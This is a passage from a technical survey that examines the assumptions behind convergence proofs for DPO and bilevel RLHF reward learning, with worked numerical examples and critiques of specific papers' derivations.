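| Li, Wei and colleagues | Tabular softmax policy, many states | Exact gradient, uniform start, long horizon | Some problems take more than exponential time |
| Nika and colleagues | Linear reward, loglinear policy | Realizability, rewards in [0, 1], a policy feature for every prompt–response pair | Shortfall in true reward as a sum of penalty, data and optimization terms |
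| Chen and colleagues | Linear preference model | Realizability, exact optimum in every round | Near-best true reward from a number of comparisons polynomial in $R_{\max}$ |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | General reward class | Bradley–Terry labels, bounded rewards, exact reward fit in every round | Total penalised shortfall of order $e^{1/\beta}\log T$ |
| Li, Yi and colleagues | Loglinear policy | Known linear reward, uncovered features shrinking as $1/n$ | Penalised shortfall of order $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$ with exact gradients |

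## What do proofs for DPO assume?

DPO has a single training loss, so proofs about it don't need the policy-gradient theory that the second stage of RLHF requires. As in reward learning, the loss is convex if the preferred response's margin over the rejected one is linear in the parameters. But convexity alone doesn't make convergence fast or even ensure that the loss has a minimum, as an example with a single pair of responses shows.

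### One pair of responses

Take a tabular policy, one prompt and two responses, and let $m$ be the lead of the preferred response in implicit reward. Training starts at the reference policy, where $m=0$. If every label names the same winner, the gradient raises the winner's score at the rate $\beta\sigma(-m)$ and lowers the loser's at the same rate. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, this gives

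$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{2\beta^2}{1+e^m}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad m+e^m=2\beta^2t+1.$$

The exponential soon dominates, and $m$ then grows like $\log(2\beta^2t)$. At $\beta=0.1$, $m$ reaches 1 after 136 units of time, 5 after about 7,600 and 10 after 1.1 million. The loss falls toward zero like $1/(2\beta^2t)$, but no finite parameters make it zero, so no finite minimizer exists.

Two of the four guarantees hold here, since the gradient vanishes and the loss approaches its lowest value. But the policy keeps changing. If the better response's true lead is 1, training reaches the intended policy at time 136 and continues past it. The penalty strength $\beta$ affects only how quickly this happens.

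Now suppose that the loss contains the true probability $p$ that the first response wins, as it would with unlimited labels for the pair. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=2\beta^2\big(p-\sigma(m)\big),$$

and training stops at $m^*=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which under the Bradley–Terry model is the true lead. Near that point the remaining error shrinks geometrically, at the rate $2\beta^2p(1-p)$. At $\beta=0.1$ it halves every 176 units of time if the better response wins 73% of comparisons, every 730 if it wins 95%, and every 3,500 if it wins 99%.

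The loss is convex and smooth in both cases. Disagreement among the labels makes convergence exponential, because it gives the loss a finite minimum with positive curvature. Theorems guarantee this disagreement by assuming that the reward is bounded, which keeps $p$ away from 0 and 1, and that the loss contains $p$ itself. The second assumption is unrealistic for a dataset with one label per pair. Adding more labels doesn't always fix this, because ten independent labels for a pair with $p=95\%$ are still unanimous 60% of the time.

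With several responses and a tabular policy, the DPO loss has a minimum at finite parameter values only if, for every split of the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other group at least once. Data that rank four responses consistently from best to worst fail this condition. Shared parameters can create such a minimum by making pairs constrain one another, but if a network can order every training pair correctly and increase all the margins without limit, its loss again has no minimum at finite parameter values.

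### Exact gradients over all pairs

The theorems of Shi, Zhou and Du on samplers, which are rules for drawing pairs of responses, assume a finite minimum. They also require a tabular policy, exact gradients, a true reward in $[0,1]$, and the true preference probability for every pair of the $K$ possible responses. The sampler determines how much weight each pair has in the loss.

Let $e_T$ be the largest error in any implicit reward difference after $T$ steps. If training starts at the reference policy and the sampler draws pairs uniformly,

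$$e_T\le 0.588^T.$$

Thirteen steps reduce the error to about 0.001 for any $K$ and $\beta$. This is a strong result by the field's standards, because the policy is the intended one once every reward difference is correct.

A short calculation reproduces the factor 0.588. For each pair, the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(\text{true lead})-\sigma(\text{implicit lead})$, which equals the error times the average slope $s$ of the sigmoid between the two leads. The slope is at most 1/4. If the step size would exactly correct a pair with slope 1/4, a pair with slope $s$ keeps a fraction $1-4s$ of its error. Each lead depends on two scores, and each score responds to all of its pairs, so a step multiplies the largest error by at most $2(1-4s_{\min})$. On the first step, all leads lie between −1 and 1, where the slope is at least 0.197, so the factor is 0.427. After that, the worst case is a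 true lead of 1 and an implicit lead of 1.427. The average slope between them is 0.1765, which gives a factor of 0.588.

The argument breaks down if rewards can differ by more than about 1.76, because the factor for the first step then exceeds 1. Gradient descent with the same step size still converges, because the loss is convex in the scores, but it can be thousands of times slower. If one response has a reward 10 higher than all the others, the error in that reward halves only every 3,800 steps near the solution.

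Shi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so uniform sampling can't do better than a geometric rate in general. With three or more responses, the slope of the sigmoid differs between pairs, so a single step size can't correct all of them at once.

Their mixed samplers remove this mismatch by showing the flatter pairs more often. The method uses an identity for the slope at a true lead of $z$:

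$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}.$$

Uniform sampling supplies the constant 2. Drawing one response with probability proportional to $e^{r^*}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r^*}$ supplies the two exponentials. In the right proportions, the mixture weights each pair by exactly $1/\sigma'(z)$, which cancels the slope. A step of the right size then removes the whole first-order error and leaves only a term in the square of the error, with $e_{t+1}\le0.49\,e_t^2$ at most. Hence

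$$e_T\le 0.5^{\,2^T-1}.$$

After five steps the error is below one billionth, compared with 0.07 for the uniform bound. This is quadratic convergence, the rate of Newton's method, which also divides by the curvature.

Sampling in proportion to $e^{r^*}$ requires knowing the reward that training is supposed to find. Shi and colleagues therefore analyse a second mixture that uses the current implicit reward instead, and prove that training with it also converges quadratically. In their language-model experiments, they replace these distributions with ones that are practical to sample from.

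Much of the difference between samplers disappears when the gradient is noisy. Shi and colleagues prove that the same geometric and quadratic rates then hold only down to the scale of the noise. If noise adds an error of up to $s$ at every step, the bound for uniform sampling levels off at about $2.4s$ and the bound for mixed sampling at slightly more than $s$. With $s=0.1$, both bounds are close to these levels within a few steps.

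### What one exact step costs

If the answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000, an exact step sums over 1.25 billion pairs. For 100-token responses, it sums over around $10^{940}$ pairs and requires the true preference probability for each. The step size is also impractical. When the loss is averaged over pairs, the gradient for each score is of order $1/K$, so the rate of 0.588 requires a step size proportional to $K/\beta^2$.

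Stochastic gradient descent avoids the sum by drawing one pair at a time. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) analyses this version with a uniform reference policy. Each update still uses the true preference probability of the sampled pair, and the step size changes at every iteration. The best step size is $1/(\beta^2\sigma'(\lambda))$, where $\lambda$ lies between the pair's implicit lead and its true lead. This step sets the reward errors of the two responses to their average, so the pair's implicit lead then equals its true lead.

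Repeated averaging eventually makes all the errors equal, which is sufficient because only differences in reward matter. But with uniformly drawn pairs, each step reduces the expected variance of the errors by only a fraction $1/K$. Halving the variance takes about 35,000 steps for one-token answers and about $10^{470}$ for the 100-token ones. Choosing the best step size also requires knowing the true lead, although a line search could approximate that step size if the true preference probability were available.

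Much of this results from assuming a tabular policy, which stores a separate score for each response. A score changes only when its response appears in a pair, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons can change the scores of at most 200,000 responses. A neural network avoids this limit because it shares parameters across responses, but the theorems don't apply to it.

Some papers base practical advice about data on tabular-style bounds. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) assumes step sizes whose squares have a finite sum, and argues that DPO converges faster if it samples more pairs that have large margins and that the current policy already orders consistently. The argument compares two upper bounds, but a method with a smaller upper bound isn't necessarily faster. In the one-pair equation, a large true lead speeds up the start, where the margin grows at the rate $2\beta^2(p-\tfrac12)$, but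 slows down the end, where the error shrinks at the rate $2\beta^2p(1-p)$.

### The loglinear proof

Nika and colleagues let responses share parameters. Their DPO theorem uses a loglinear policy whose features have length at most 1. Let $v_i$ be the feature difference for the $i$-th comparison, as in reward learning. The policy's normalising sum cancels within a pair, and the lead becomes

$$z_i=\beta\,\theta^\top v_i-J_i,\qquad J_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

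DPO has now turned into logistic regression with a fixed offset for each comparison. After every gradient step, the algorithm projects $\theta$ back onto a ball of radius $B$. If $\theta^*_n$ is the minimiser on the ball for a dataset of $n$ comparisons, the theorem states that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(v_i^\top(\theta_t-\theta^*_n)\big)^2\le O\Big(\frac1\beta\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\Big)^t\Big).$$

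The left side is the mean squared error in the log odds over the training pairs. At the stated rate, with $\beta=0.1$ and 100,000 comparisons, the bound halves every 690,000 steps, and each step is a full pass over the data.

The ball guarantees that a minimum exists. If the data have a consistent winner, the minimiser lies on the edge of the ball, and the learned policy depends on $B$, which ordinary DPO training doesn't use. The only explicit condition on the data is that the two responses in each pair have different features.

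That condition is too weak for the published proof, which has the same gap as the proof for reward training. Its lower bound on the gradient's length stays positive even at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. The gradient is an average of $n$ vectors, one per comparison, and the proof bounds its squared length from below by the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, divided by $n^2$. This drops the cross terms, which can be negative. If two labellers compare the same pair and disagree, for example, their two vectors cancel at the minimum. The proof therefore fails for the kind of disagreement that creates a finite minimum.

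The theorem's rate also doesn't match its derivation. Nika and colleagues obtain a smoothness constant of $\beta^2e^{2\beta(B+J)}$, where $J$ is the largest absolute offset, and a PL constant that contains $\beta/n$ and several more exponentials. Dividing the PL constant by the smoothness constant gives something proportional to $1/(\beta n)$, but the theorem has $\beta/n$. The derivation also drops a factor of $\beta$ between two lines, and restoring it removes $\beta$ from the ratio except inside the exponentials. The theorem's $O(\cdot)$ notation hides those exponentials, although they belong in the rate. Even when $\beta(B+J)=1$, they multiply it by about 0.000005.

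A sounder rate comes straight from the second derivative, which is $\beta^2$ times the one for a linear reward, with $\sigma'$ taken at the lead $z_i$. The logistic's curvature $\sigma'$ is at most 1/4 everywhere, and no $v_i$ is longer than 2, so the loss is smooth with constant $\beta^2$ however large the ball is. Smoothness is cheap here, and the exponential in the published constant is unnecessary. The lower bound on curvature is the expensive part. If no lead on the ball exceeds $M$, the curvature is at least $\beta^2\sigma'(M)\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance $\Sigma$ of the $v_i$, and $\sigma'(M)$ shrinks like $e^{-M}$. With $\lambda_{\max}$ for the largest eigenvalue, projected gradient descent then reduces the squared error by at least the factor

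$$1-4\,\sigma'(M)\,\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

per step. At $M=10$, with eigenvalues that differ by a factor of 100, the guarantee is a halving every 380,000 steps. The number of comparisons matters only through $\Sigma$, which must be invertible, and that takes at least as many comparisons as there are features.

Smoothness also depends on the choice of parameters. Nika and colleagues show that the tabular DPO loss isn't smooth if the parameters are the probabilities themselves, because the gradient then contains $1/\pi(y_w\mid x)$, which is unbounded. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' result because their parameters are the scores inside the softmax, and the same loss has bounded curvature in those parameters.

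### From the training loss to the true reward

Combining the optimization result with a statistical one, Nika and colleagues bound the DPO policy's shortfall in true reward, up to constants, by

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}+\frac1\beta\Big(1-\frac\beta n\Big)^t,$$

where $d_P$ is the number of policy features. The best compromise between the first two terms is a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. That is about 0.2 for 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons. Correcting the optimization proof would change only the last term. Nika and colleagues add that large language models usually have more features than comparisons, and in that regime their bound for RLHF is the smaller one.

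Like the RLHF bound, this one assumes that the true reward is linear in known features. It also assumes that the reference policy is loglinear and that the policy features can express every reward the reward features can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows with a small example that if the policy class doesn't contain the intended policy, exactly minimising the DPO loss can produce a wrong policy even with unlimited data.

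Nika and colleagues argue that DPO handles a reward that is only within $\epsilon$ of linear better than RLHF does, but their argument treats a KL distance as bounded when $\beta$ is lowered. RLHF's error bound has an extra term of $2\epsilon$. DPO's bound instead has the smaller of $2\epsilon$ and a multiple of $\beta$ times the KL distance between the intended policy and its best loglinear fit. Lowering $\beta$ would shrink the second quantity if the KL distance stayed bounded. However, the intended policy depends on $r^*/\beta$, so an error of $\epsilon$ in the reward becomes an error of $\epsilon/\beta$ in the log probabilities, and the KL distance can grow at the same rate. The product then stays of order $\epsilon$, and DPO loses its advantage.

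A more basic mismatch with language models is that the proof gives each whole response a fixed feature vector, which makes the normalising sum cancel, whereas a language model normalises at every token. After the first token on which two responses differ, their contexts differ, so their normalising sums also differ and don't cancel. The lead then contains differences of log-sum-exp functions, which are neither convex nor concave in general. So the DPO loss for multi-token responses can be non-convex even if training updates only the network's last layer.

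### Response vectors and the comparison graph

*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* (NeurIPS 2025) uses a parameterisation closer to a language model's output layer. The network maps the prompt to a vector, the query embedding, and scores each possible output by the inner product of this embedding with the output's own vector, the unembedding. The paper proves that gradient descent on the DPO loss converges geometrically from a finite dataset. The proof assumes a realizable setting, such as one where preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is linear in the representations of queries and responses.

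The rate depends on the condition number of the matrix of query embeddings and on two properties of the comparison graph, in which each response is a node and an edge joins two responses that labellers have compared. The first property is algebraic connectivity, which measures how hard it is to cut the graph into pieces. The second is the maximum degree, which is the largest number of comparisons involving any one response.

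In a simplified case where every query comes with the same comparisons and all pairs have equal curvature, the second derivative of the loss factors into the covariance of the query embeddings and the Laplacian matrix of the graph. The Laplacian's smallest relevant eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity, and its largest is at most twice the maximum degree. The ratio of the connectivity to this upper bound is about 1/4,000 for 100 responses compared only with their neighbours in a chain, and about 1/2 if labellers compare all pairs. If the graph splits into two disconnected parts, the connectivity is zero and no geometric rate follows, because the data don't determine how the rewards in one part compare with those in the other.

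This condition is easier to act on than an abstract bound on a covariance matrix, because whoever collects the data can choose which responses to compare. The paper also proves that the learned reward differences converge to the true ones, which is a stronger result than reaching the minimum of the loss. The result applies most clearly to one-token answers, because a language model has an unembedding for each token but not for a whole response. For longer answers, the normalising sums reappear.

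### General networks

When the network's inner layers train too, the lead is no longer linear. Write $h(\theta)$ for the log odds $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ and $g$ for its gradient. The second derivative of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\beta^2\sigma'(z)\,gg^\top-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\nabla^2h(\theta).$$

The loglinear proofs analyse only the first term, which never curves downward. The second term contains the network's curvature, which the logistic function does not constrain. At the start of training the coefficients are $\beta^2/4$ and $\beta/2$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the second coefficient is 20 times the first. Papers that replace the network with its linear approximation remove the second term, which reduces the problem to the loglinear case. Other papers assume whatever bound their proofs need.

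The convergence appendix of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, is an example of how little follows from smoothness alone. They propose constrained preference optimization (CPO), which demands a larger lead by subtracting

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

from $z$, where $\gamma$ is a tuning parameter. At $\gamma=0$ the method is DPO, so the convergence result covers both. Assuming smoothness and boundedness, Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches a stationary point. They obtain a rate of order $1/T$ for the loss only if the log ratios are linear in the parameters. For a real network, then, the theorem delivers the first of the four promises and none of the others.

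The fixed extra margin is an approximation. CPO's derivation requires the optimal policy's probabilities, but Yang and colleagues substitute the reference policy's to keep the objective from changing during training. Their bound on the resulting error is proportional to $\gamma/q_0^2$, where $q_0=p_{\min}e^{-2R_{\max}/\beta}$, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest relevant reference probability and $R_{\max}$ bounds the reward. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $p_{\min}=1\%$, the factor $1/q_0^2$ is about $2\times10^{21}$, so the bound is informative only if $\gamma$ is extremely small.

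For a variant of CPO, Yang and colleagues also show that a policy with a small excess training loss is close to the best policy in the class. Their proof requires every preference probability under that best policy to stay away from 0 and 1. They call this condition mild, and bounded parameters do satisfy it, but the permitted error in the log odds grows as $1/\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the lowest value of $\sigma'$ over the pairs. The same excess loss permits an error 74 times larger when the widest lead is 10 than when all leads are 0. The result also assumes a small excess loss, which the convergence theorem for general networks doesn't establish.

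Strong convexity appears in two papers from late 2026, both times on a bounded set. *TPO* (2026), a version of DPO for prompts unlike the training data, returns to a lead that is linear in the parameters. With parameters of length at most $B$, features of length at most $C_\phi$ and an assumed lower bound $\lambda$ on the covariance of the feature differences, the loss is strongly convex with constant

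$$\lambda\,\beta^2\sigma'(M_\beta),\qquad M_\beta=4\beta BC_\phi.$$

When $BC_\phi=10$, the constant is $0.00018\lambda$ at $\beta=0.1$ and about $4\times10^{-18}\lambda$ at $\beta=1$. A stronger penalty weakens this guarantee because the proof allows leads ten times as wide on the same set of parameters.

*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) proves strong convexity in the scores of $K$ responses, each limited to $[-B,B]$. For complete rankings, the proof uses the fact that a softmax of such scores gives each response a probability of at least $e^{-2B}/K$, which is also the lower bound on curvature. For four responses and $B=5$, this bound is about 0.00001. Strong convexity in the scores doesn't imply strong convexity in the weights of a network that computes them. For instance, if a score is the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't have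 a unique minimum in the weights.

| Result | Model class | Main assumptions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, uniform sampler | Tabular policy | Rewards in [0, 1], exact gradient over all pairs | Error in every reward difference at most $0.588^T$ |
| Shi and colleagues, mixed samplers | Tabular policy | The same, plus sampling by the true or implicit reward | Quadratic convergence of every reward difference; with noise, only down to the noise scale |
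| *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* | Separate score for each response | Uniform reference policy, true preference probabilities, step size tuned to each pair | Shrinking variance of the reward errors under stochastic updates |
| Nika and colleagues | Loglinear policy | Realizability, projection onto a ball, distinct features within each pair | Stated rate $\frac1\beta(1-\frac\beta n)^t$ to the minimiser on the ball; the proof has gaps |
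| *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* | Query embeddings and response unembeddings | Realizability, well-conditioned queries, connected comparison graph | Geometric convergence of the loss; reward differences converge to the true ones |
| *TPO* | Lead linear in the parameters | Bounded parameters and features, feature covariance bounded below | Strong convexity with a constant that shrinks as $e^{-M_\beta}$ |
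| *LatentCP-DPO* | Scores of $K$ responses | Scores in $[-B,B]$ | Strong convexity in the scores; for rankings, with a constant of order $e^{-2B}/K$ |
| Yang and colleagues | General network | Smoothness and boundedness | Convergence to a stationary point; a rate of $1/T$ for the loss only with linear log ratios |

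## What do proofs for bilevel reward learning assume?

In the proofs for DPO, the responses that people compare come from a dataset or from a sampler that the theorist chooses. When RLHF runs in rounds, they come from the policy itself, yet the usual procedure refits the reward to the latest comparisons as though they were a fixed dataset. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, argue that this optimises the wrong objective, because a different reward would have led to a different policy and so to different pairs. They write reward learning and policy training as one bilevel problem:

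$$\min_\phi\;\Phi(\phi)=F\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta J(\phi,\theta).$$

The lower objective $J$ is the average reward $r_\phi$ of a policy with parameters $\theta$, minus any penalty. The upper loss $F$ is the usual logistic loss of the reward model, averaged over pairs that the policy generates.

### The hypergradient

A small change in $\phi$ affects $\Phi$ directly, by changing the prediction for a given pair, and indirectly, by changing $\theta^*$ and therefore the pairs themselves. The direct effect is easy to compute, but the indirect effect requires the derivative of $\theta^*$ with respect to $\phi$, and there is no formula for this derivative when the model is a neural network.

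Implicit differentiation gets round this. At a maximum the gradient of $J$ is zero, and this holds for every $\phi$:

$$\nabla_\theta J\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big)=0.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\phi$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J+\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\;\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=0.$$

Solving for the derivative and putting it into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla\Phi=\nabla_\phi F-\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big]^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta F.$$

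The matrix in brackets is the Hessian of the lower objective. It has a row and a column for every policy parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries. A second problem is that if $J$ is flat in some direction at its maximum, the Hessian has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

A nearly flat maximum can be harmless, though. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and the KL penalty has strength $\beta$. Let the policy's only parameter be the log odds $u$ of the better response, and let $d$ be that response's learned reward minus the other's. At the optimum, $u=d/\beta$. The second derivative of $J$ in $u$ is $-\beta p(1-p)$, and the mixed derivative in $u$ and $d$ is $p(1-p)$. With $d=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the inverse Hessian has a magnitude of about 220,000, but the mixed derivative is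 about 0.000045, and the product of their magnitudes is exactly 10, or $1/\beta$. A proof that bounds the two factors separately doesn't account for this cancellation.

Including the indirect term isn't always an improvement either. At the true reward the direct term is zero, because no other prediction has a lower average loss. The indirect term generally isn't zero there, and following it lowers the loss by moving the policy towards pairs whose labels are easier to predict.

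Suppose the better response has a true lead of 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy draws both members of each pair independently. Two copies of the same response get a random label, which gives a loss of 0.693 whatever the reward. Two different responses give an average loss of 0.582 if the reward is correct. But the correct reward produces a policy that gives the better response 99.995% of the time, so nearly every pair consists of identical responses and the average loss is 0.693. A learned lead of about 0.15 produces a policy that gives the better response 81% of the time, which lowers the average loss to 0.684. This is the global minimum of $\Phi$, so minimising $\Phi$ gives the wrong reward. The procedure that Chakraborty and colleagues criticise, which ignores the indirect term, would be stationary at the true lead. Discarding pairs of identical responses removes the bias in this example,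 but not with three or more responses, because some pairs are still more predictable than others.

### PARL and its four assumptions

Chakraborty and colleagues run several policy-gradient steps for the current reward, update the reward using the hypergradient at the resulting policy, and repeat. Their theorem needs four assumptions.

1. The gradient of the upper loss is Lipschitz in the policy parameters.
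2. Rewards are bounded, and they are Lipschitz in the reward parameters.
3. The policy's probabilities are Lipschitz in $\theta$, and so are the first and second derivatives of its log probabilities. The first derivatives are also bounded.
4. The lower loss $-J$ satisfies the PL condition with a constant $\mu$ and has a unique minimum, and every eigenvalue of its Hessian lies in $[-\hat l,-\hat\mu]$ or in $[\hat\mu,\hat l]$.

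The proof relies most on its fourth assumption. PL makes the inner policy steps converge geometrically, uniqueness makes $\theta^*(\phi)$ a function, and the gap around zero in the Hessian's eigenvalues makes the Hessian invertible. Together these conditions amount to strong convexity, although Chakraborty and colleagues say a non-convex loss can meet them because they permit negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues vary continuously with $\theta$, so none can move from $-\hat\mu$ to $\hat\mu$ without crossing the gap. Since they are all positive at the minimum, they must be positive everywhere. But a bounded return on an unbounded parameter space cannot be strongly convex.

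The arguments offered in its support are also weak. For the PL condition, Chakraborty and colleagues cite the work of Mei and colleagues on softmax policies, where the constant depends on the policy's current probabilities and has no fixed lower bound. For the eigenvalues, they use a formula for the policy Hessian that leaves out a term. The second derivative of an average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\big(\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta+\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta^\top\big)\Big],$$

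and the published formula contains only the first part. With two responses that have rewards $D$ and 0 and are equally likely, the formula gives a curvature of $-D/8$ in the log odds, when the true curvature is zero. The algorithm inverts the same incomplete matrix.

Granting the assumptions, the theorem states that after $T$ reward updates

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla\Phi(\phi_t)\|^2\le\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{\Phi(\phi_0)-\Phi^*}{\delta_1}+\frac{C\,\eta}{\mu\,(1-\eta)}\right).$$

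Here $\delta_1$ depends on the step size, $C$ combines smoothness constants, and $\eta<1$ is the factor by which each policy step shrinks the lower-level error. Since $1-\eta$ is proportional to $\mu$, the second term scales as $1/\mu^2$. That term has the form of a geometric series, which is consistent with a schedule of $t$ policy steps before the $t$-th reward update. On that schedule, 1,000 reward updates would need about 500,000 policy steps.

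This is only the first of the four promises, because $\Phi$ isn't convex. Chakraborty and colleagues assume oracles that return every gradient, Hessian and mixed derivative exactly, so $T$ in the theorem is the number of updates and excludes the episodes needed to estimate those quantities. They nevertheless call the rate a sample complexity and describe $T$ as the number of episodes.

Their experiments used simulated robots that walked, opened a door or pressed a button. A program that knew the true reward compared pairs of clips in place of a human, sometimes with deliberate mistakes or short-sighted judgments. Over five random seeds, the method performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier preference-based methods. After half a million steps, its robot could open the door, while the robot trained with PEBBLE, one of those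 earlier methods, was stuck. These results are useful evidence about the algorithm, but they hardly test the theorem. The policies were neural networks with 256 or 1,024 units per hidden layer, and the implementation used first-order approximations, which avoid the second derivatives that the theorem assumes to be exact.

*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) explicitly assumes strong convexity. It aims to learn a reward model that works on topics without collected comparisons. The problem is bilevel because Jia judges the reward by the policy it produces. The lower level trains a policy on example answers weighted by $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, and the upper level measures how well that policy's probabilities rank the preferred answers in existing data. The algorithm differentiates through each of the $D$ steps of policy training instead of inverting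 a Hessian.

Jia's proof assumes that $-\log\pi_\theta$ is both strongly convex and Lipschitz in the policy parameters, but these conditions can hold together only on a bounded set. After $K$ reward updates, the average squared gradient is at most of order $1/K+1/\beta^2$, plus a noise term that more updates don't reduce. Ignoring constants, the $1/\beta^2$ term is 100 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.016 at $\beta=8$, but the theorem also caps $\beta$.

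The experiments used Flan-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, with 50 to 200 policy steps per reward update. On question answering, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to the reference answers in 62.5% to 70.0% of cases, depending on the group of topics, compared with 58.3% to 64.7% for PPO with example answers from the target topics. The method can evidently work at this scale, but strong convexity can't be the reason. Jia trained the model with LoRA, which learns the product of two small matrices. Scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged, so the objective lacks the unique minimum that strong convexity requires.

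### Differentiating the optimal policy itself

The cancellation in the two-response example suggests another route. The optimal policy for a KL-penalised one-step problem has a closed form, so its derivative does too:

$$\nabla_\phi\pi_\phi(y)=\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y')\big]\Big).$$

A response becomes more likely if its reward rises by more than the average. This involves no Hessian and holds even though $J$ is non-convex in the softmax scores.

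Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, extend this to problems with many states, where an action also affects what happens next. With an entropy penalty, the optimal value $V^*(s)$ of each state satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{r_\phi(s,a)+\gamma_d\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')}{\beta}\right),$$

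with $P$ the transition probabilities and $\gamma_d<1$ the discount factor. Differentiating this equation gives

$$\nabla_\phi V^*=(I-\gamma_d P^*)^{-1}\,\bar g,$$

where $P^*$ contains the transition probabilities under the optimal policy and $\bar g(s)$ is the average reward gradient in state $s$. A matrix inverse appears again, but this one always exists, because each application of $\gamma_dP^*$ shrinks a vector's largest entry by at least the factor $\gamma_d$. It can magnify errors by at most $1/(1-\gamma_d)$, which is 100 at $\gamma_d=0.99$. The resulting algorithms reach a stationary point to accuracy $\epsilon$ in order $1/\epsilon$ reward updates with exact gradients. A version that works from samples needs about $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ updates and $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples.

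The curvature assumption in PARL therefore comes from differentiating through the policy's parameters instead of its probabilities, and the bilevel problem itself doesn't require it. Differentiating through the probabilities avoids the assumption but requires a tabular policy, because the equation for $V^*$ describes the best of all policies. A network that can represent only some of them may have a different optimum, which responds differently when the reward changes.

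### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid the derivative of the optimal policy altogether. They point out that the returns in reinforcement learning aren't known to satisfy a PL condition with one fixed constant. Their method trains the reward and a policy $\pi$ together on a single objective,

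$$F(\phi,\pi)+\lambda\,p(\phi,\pi),$$

in which $p$ measures how far $\pi$ is from optimal for the reward $r_\phi$. The value penalty is the shortfall in the lower objective, $p=\max_{\pi'}J(\phi,\pi')-J(\phi,\pi)$. Its gradient is simple because the lower objective is flat at its maximum. A small change in $\phi$ moves the best policy, but to first order that movement has no effect on the maximum itself. In the one-step case,

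$$\nabla_\phi p=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi].$$

The computation needs samples from two policies, the current one and a nearly optimal one for the current reward, and no second derivatives.

The second option is the Bellman penalty, which evaluates the policy's action probabilities in each state, assuming that all later actions will be optimal. It is strongly convex in those probabilities whenever the lower problem contains a strongly convex regulariser. In the one-step case with a KL penalty, both options equal $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$. Shen and colleagues also observe that putting the closed-form policy into the upper loss gives the DPO loss, except that the pairs come from the policy being trained.

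To enforce the constraint with a lower-level shortfall below $\delta$, the penalty weight $\lambda$ must be of order $1/\delta$ for the value penalty and $1/\sqrt\delta$ for the Bellman penalty. The algorithm then takes about $\lambda/\epsilon$ joint updates to bring the average squared gradient of the penalised objective below $\epsilon$. Each update requires about $\log(\lambda^2/\epsilon)$ steps of policy mirror descent, an inner solver that revises the action probabilities in every state. With all constants equal to 1 and $\delta=\epsilon=0.01$, the value penalty leads to 10,000 joint updates with about 14 inner steps each. This count assumes the starting policy is already optimal for the starting reward. If it isn't, the initial penalty is also multiplied by $\lambda$, and the bound grows as $\lambda^2/\epsilon$.

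The remaining assumptions are milder than PARL's, but they don't suit text much better. States and actions must be finite, and the theory linking local solutions of the penalised problem to those of the original problem treats the action probabilities as the parameters. The convergence theorem also requires either a one-step problem or one in which every policy can eventually reach every state from every other. Token-by-token generation doesn't meet the second condition, because a growing response never returns to an earlier state. Text generation therefore has to be treated as a one-step problem, in which each complete response is one of $10^{470}$ actions.

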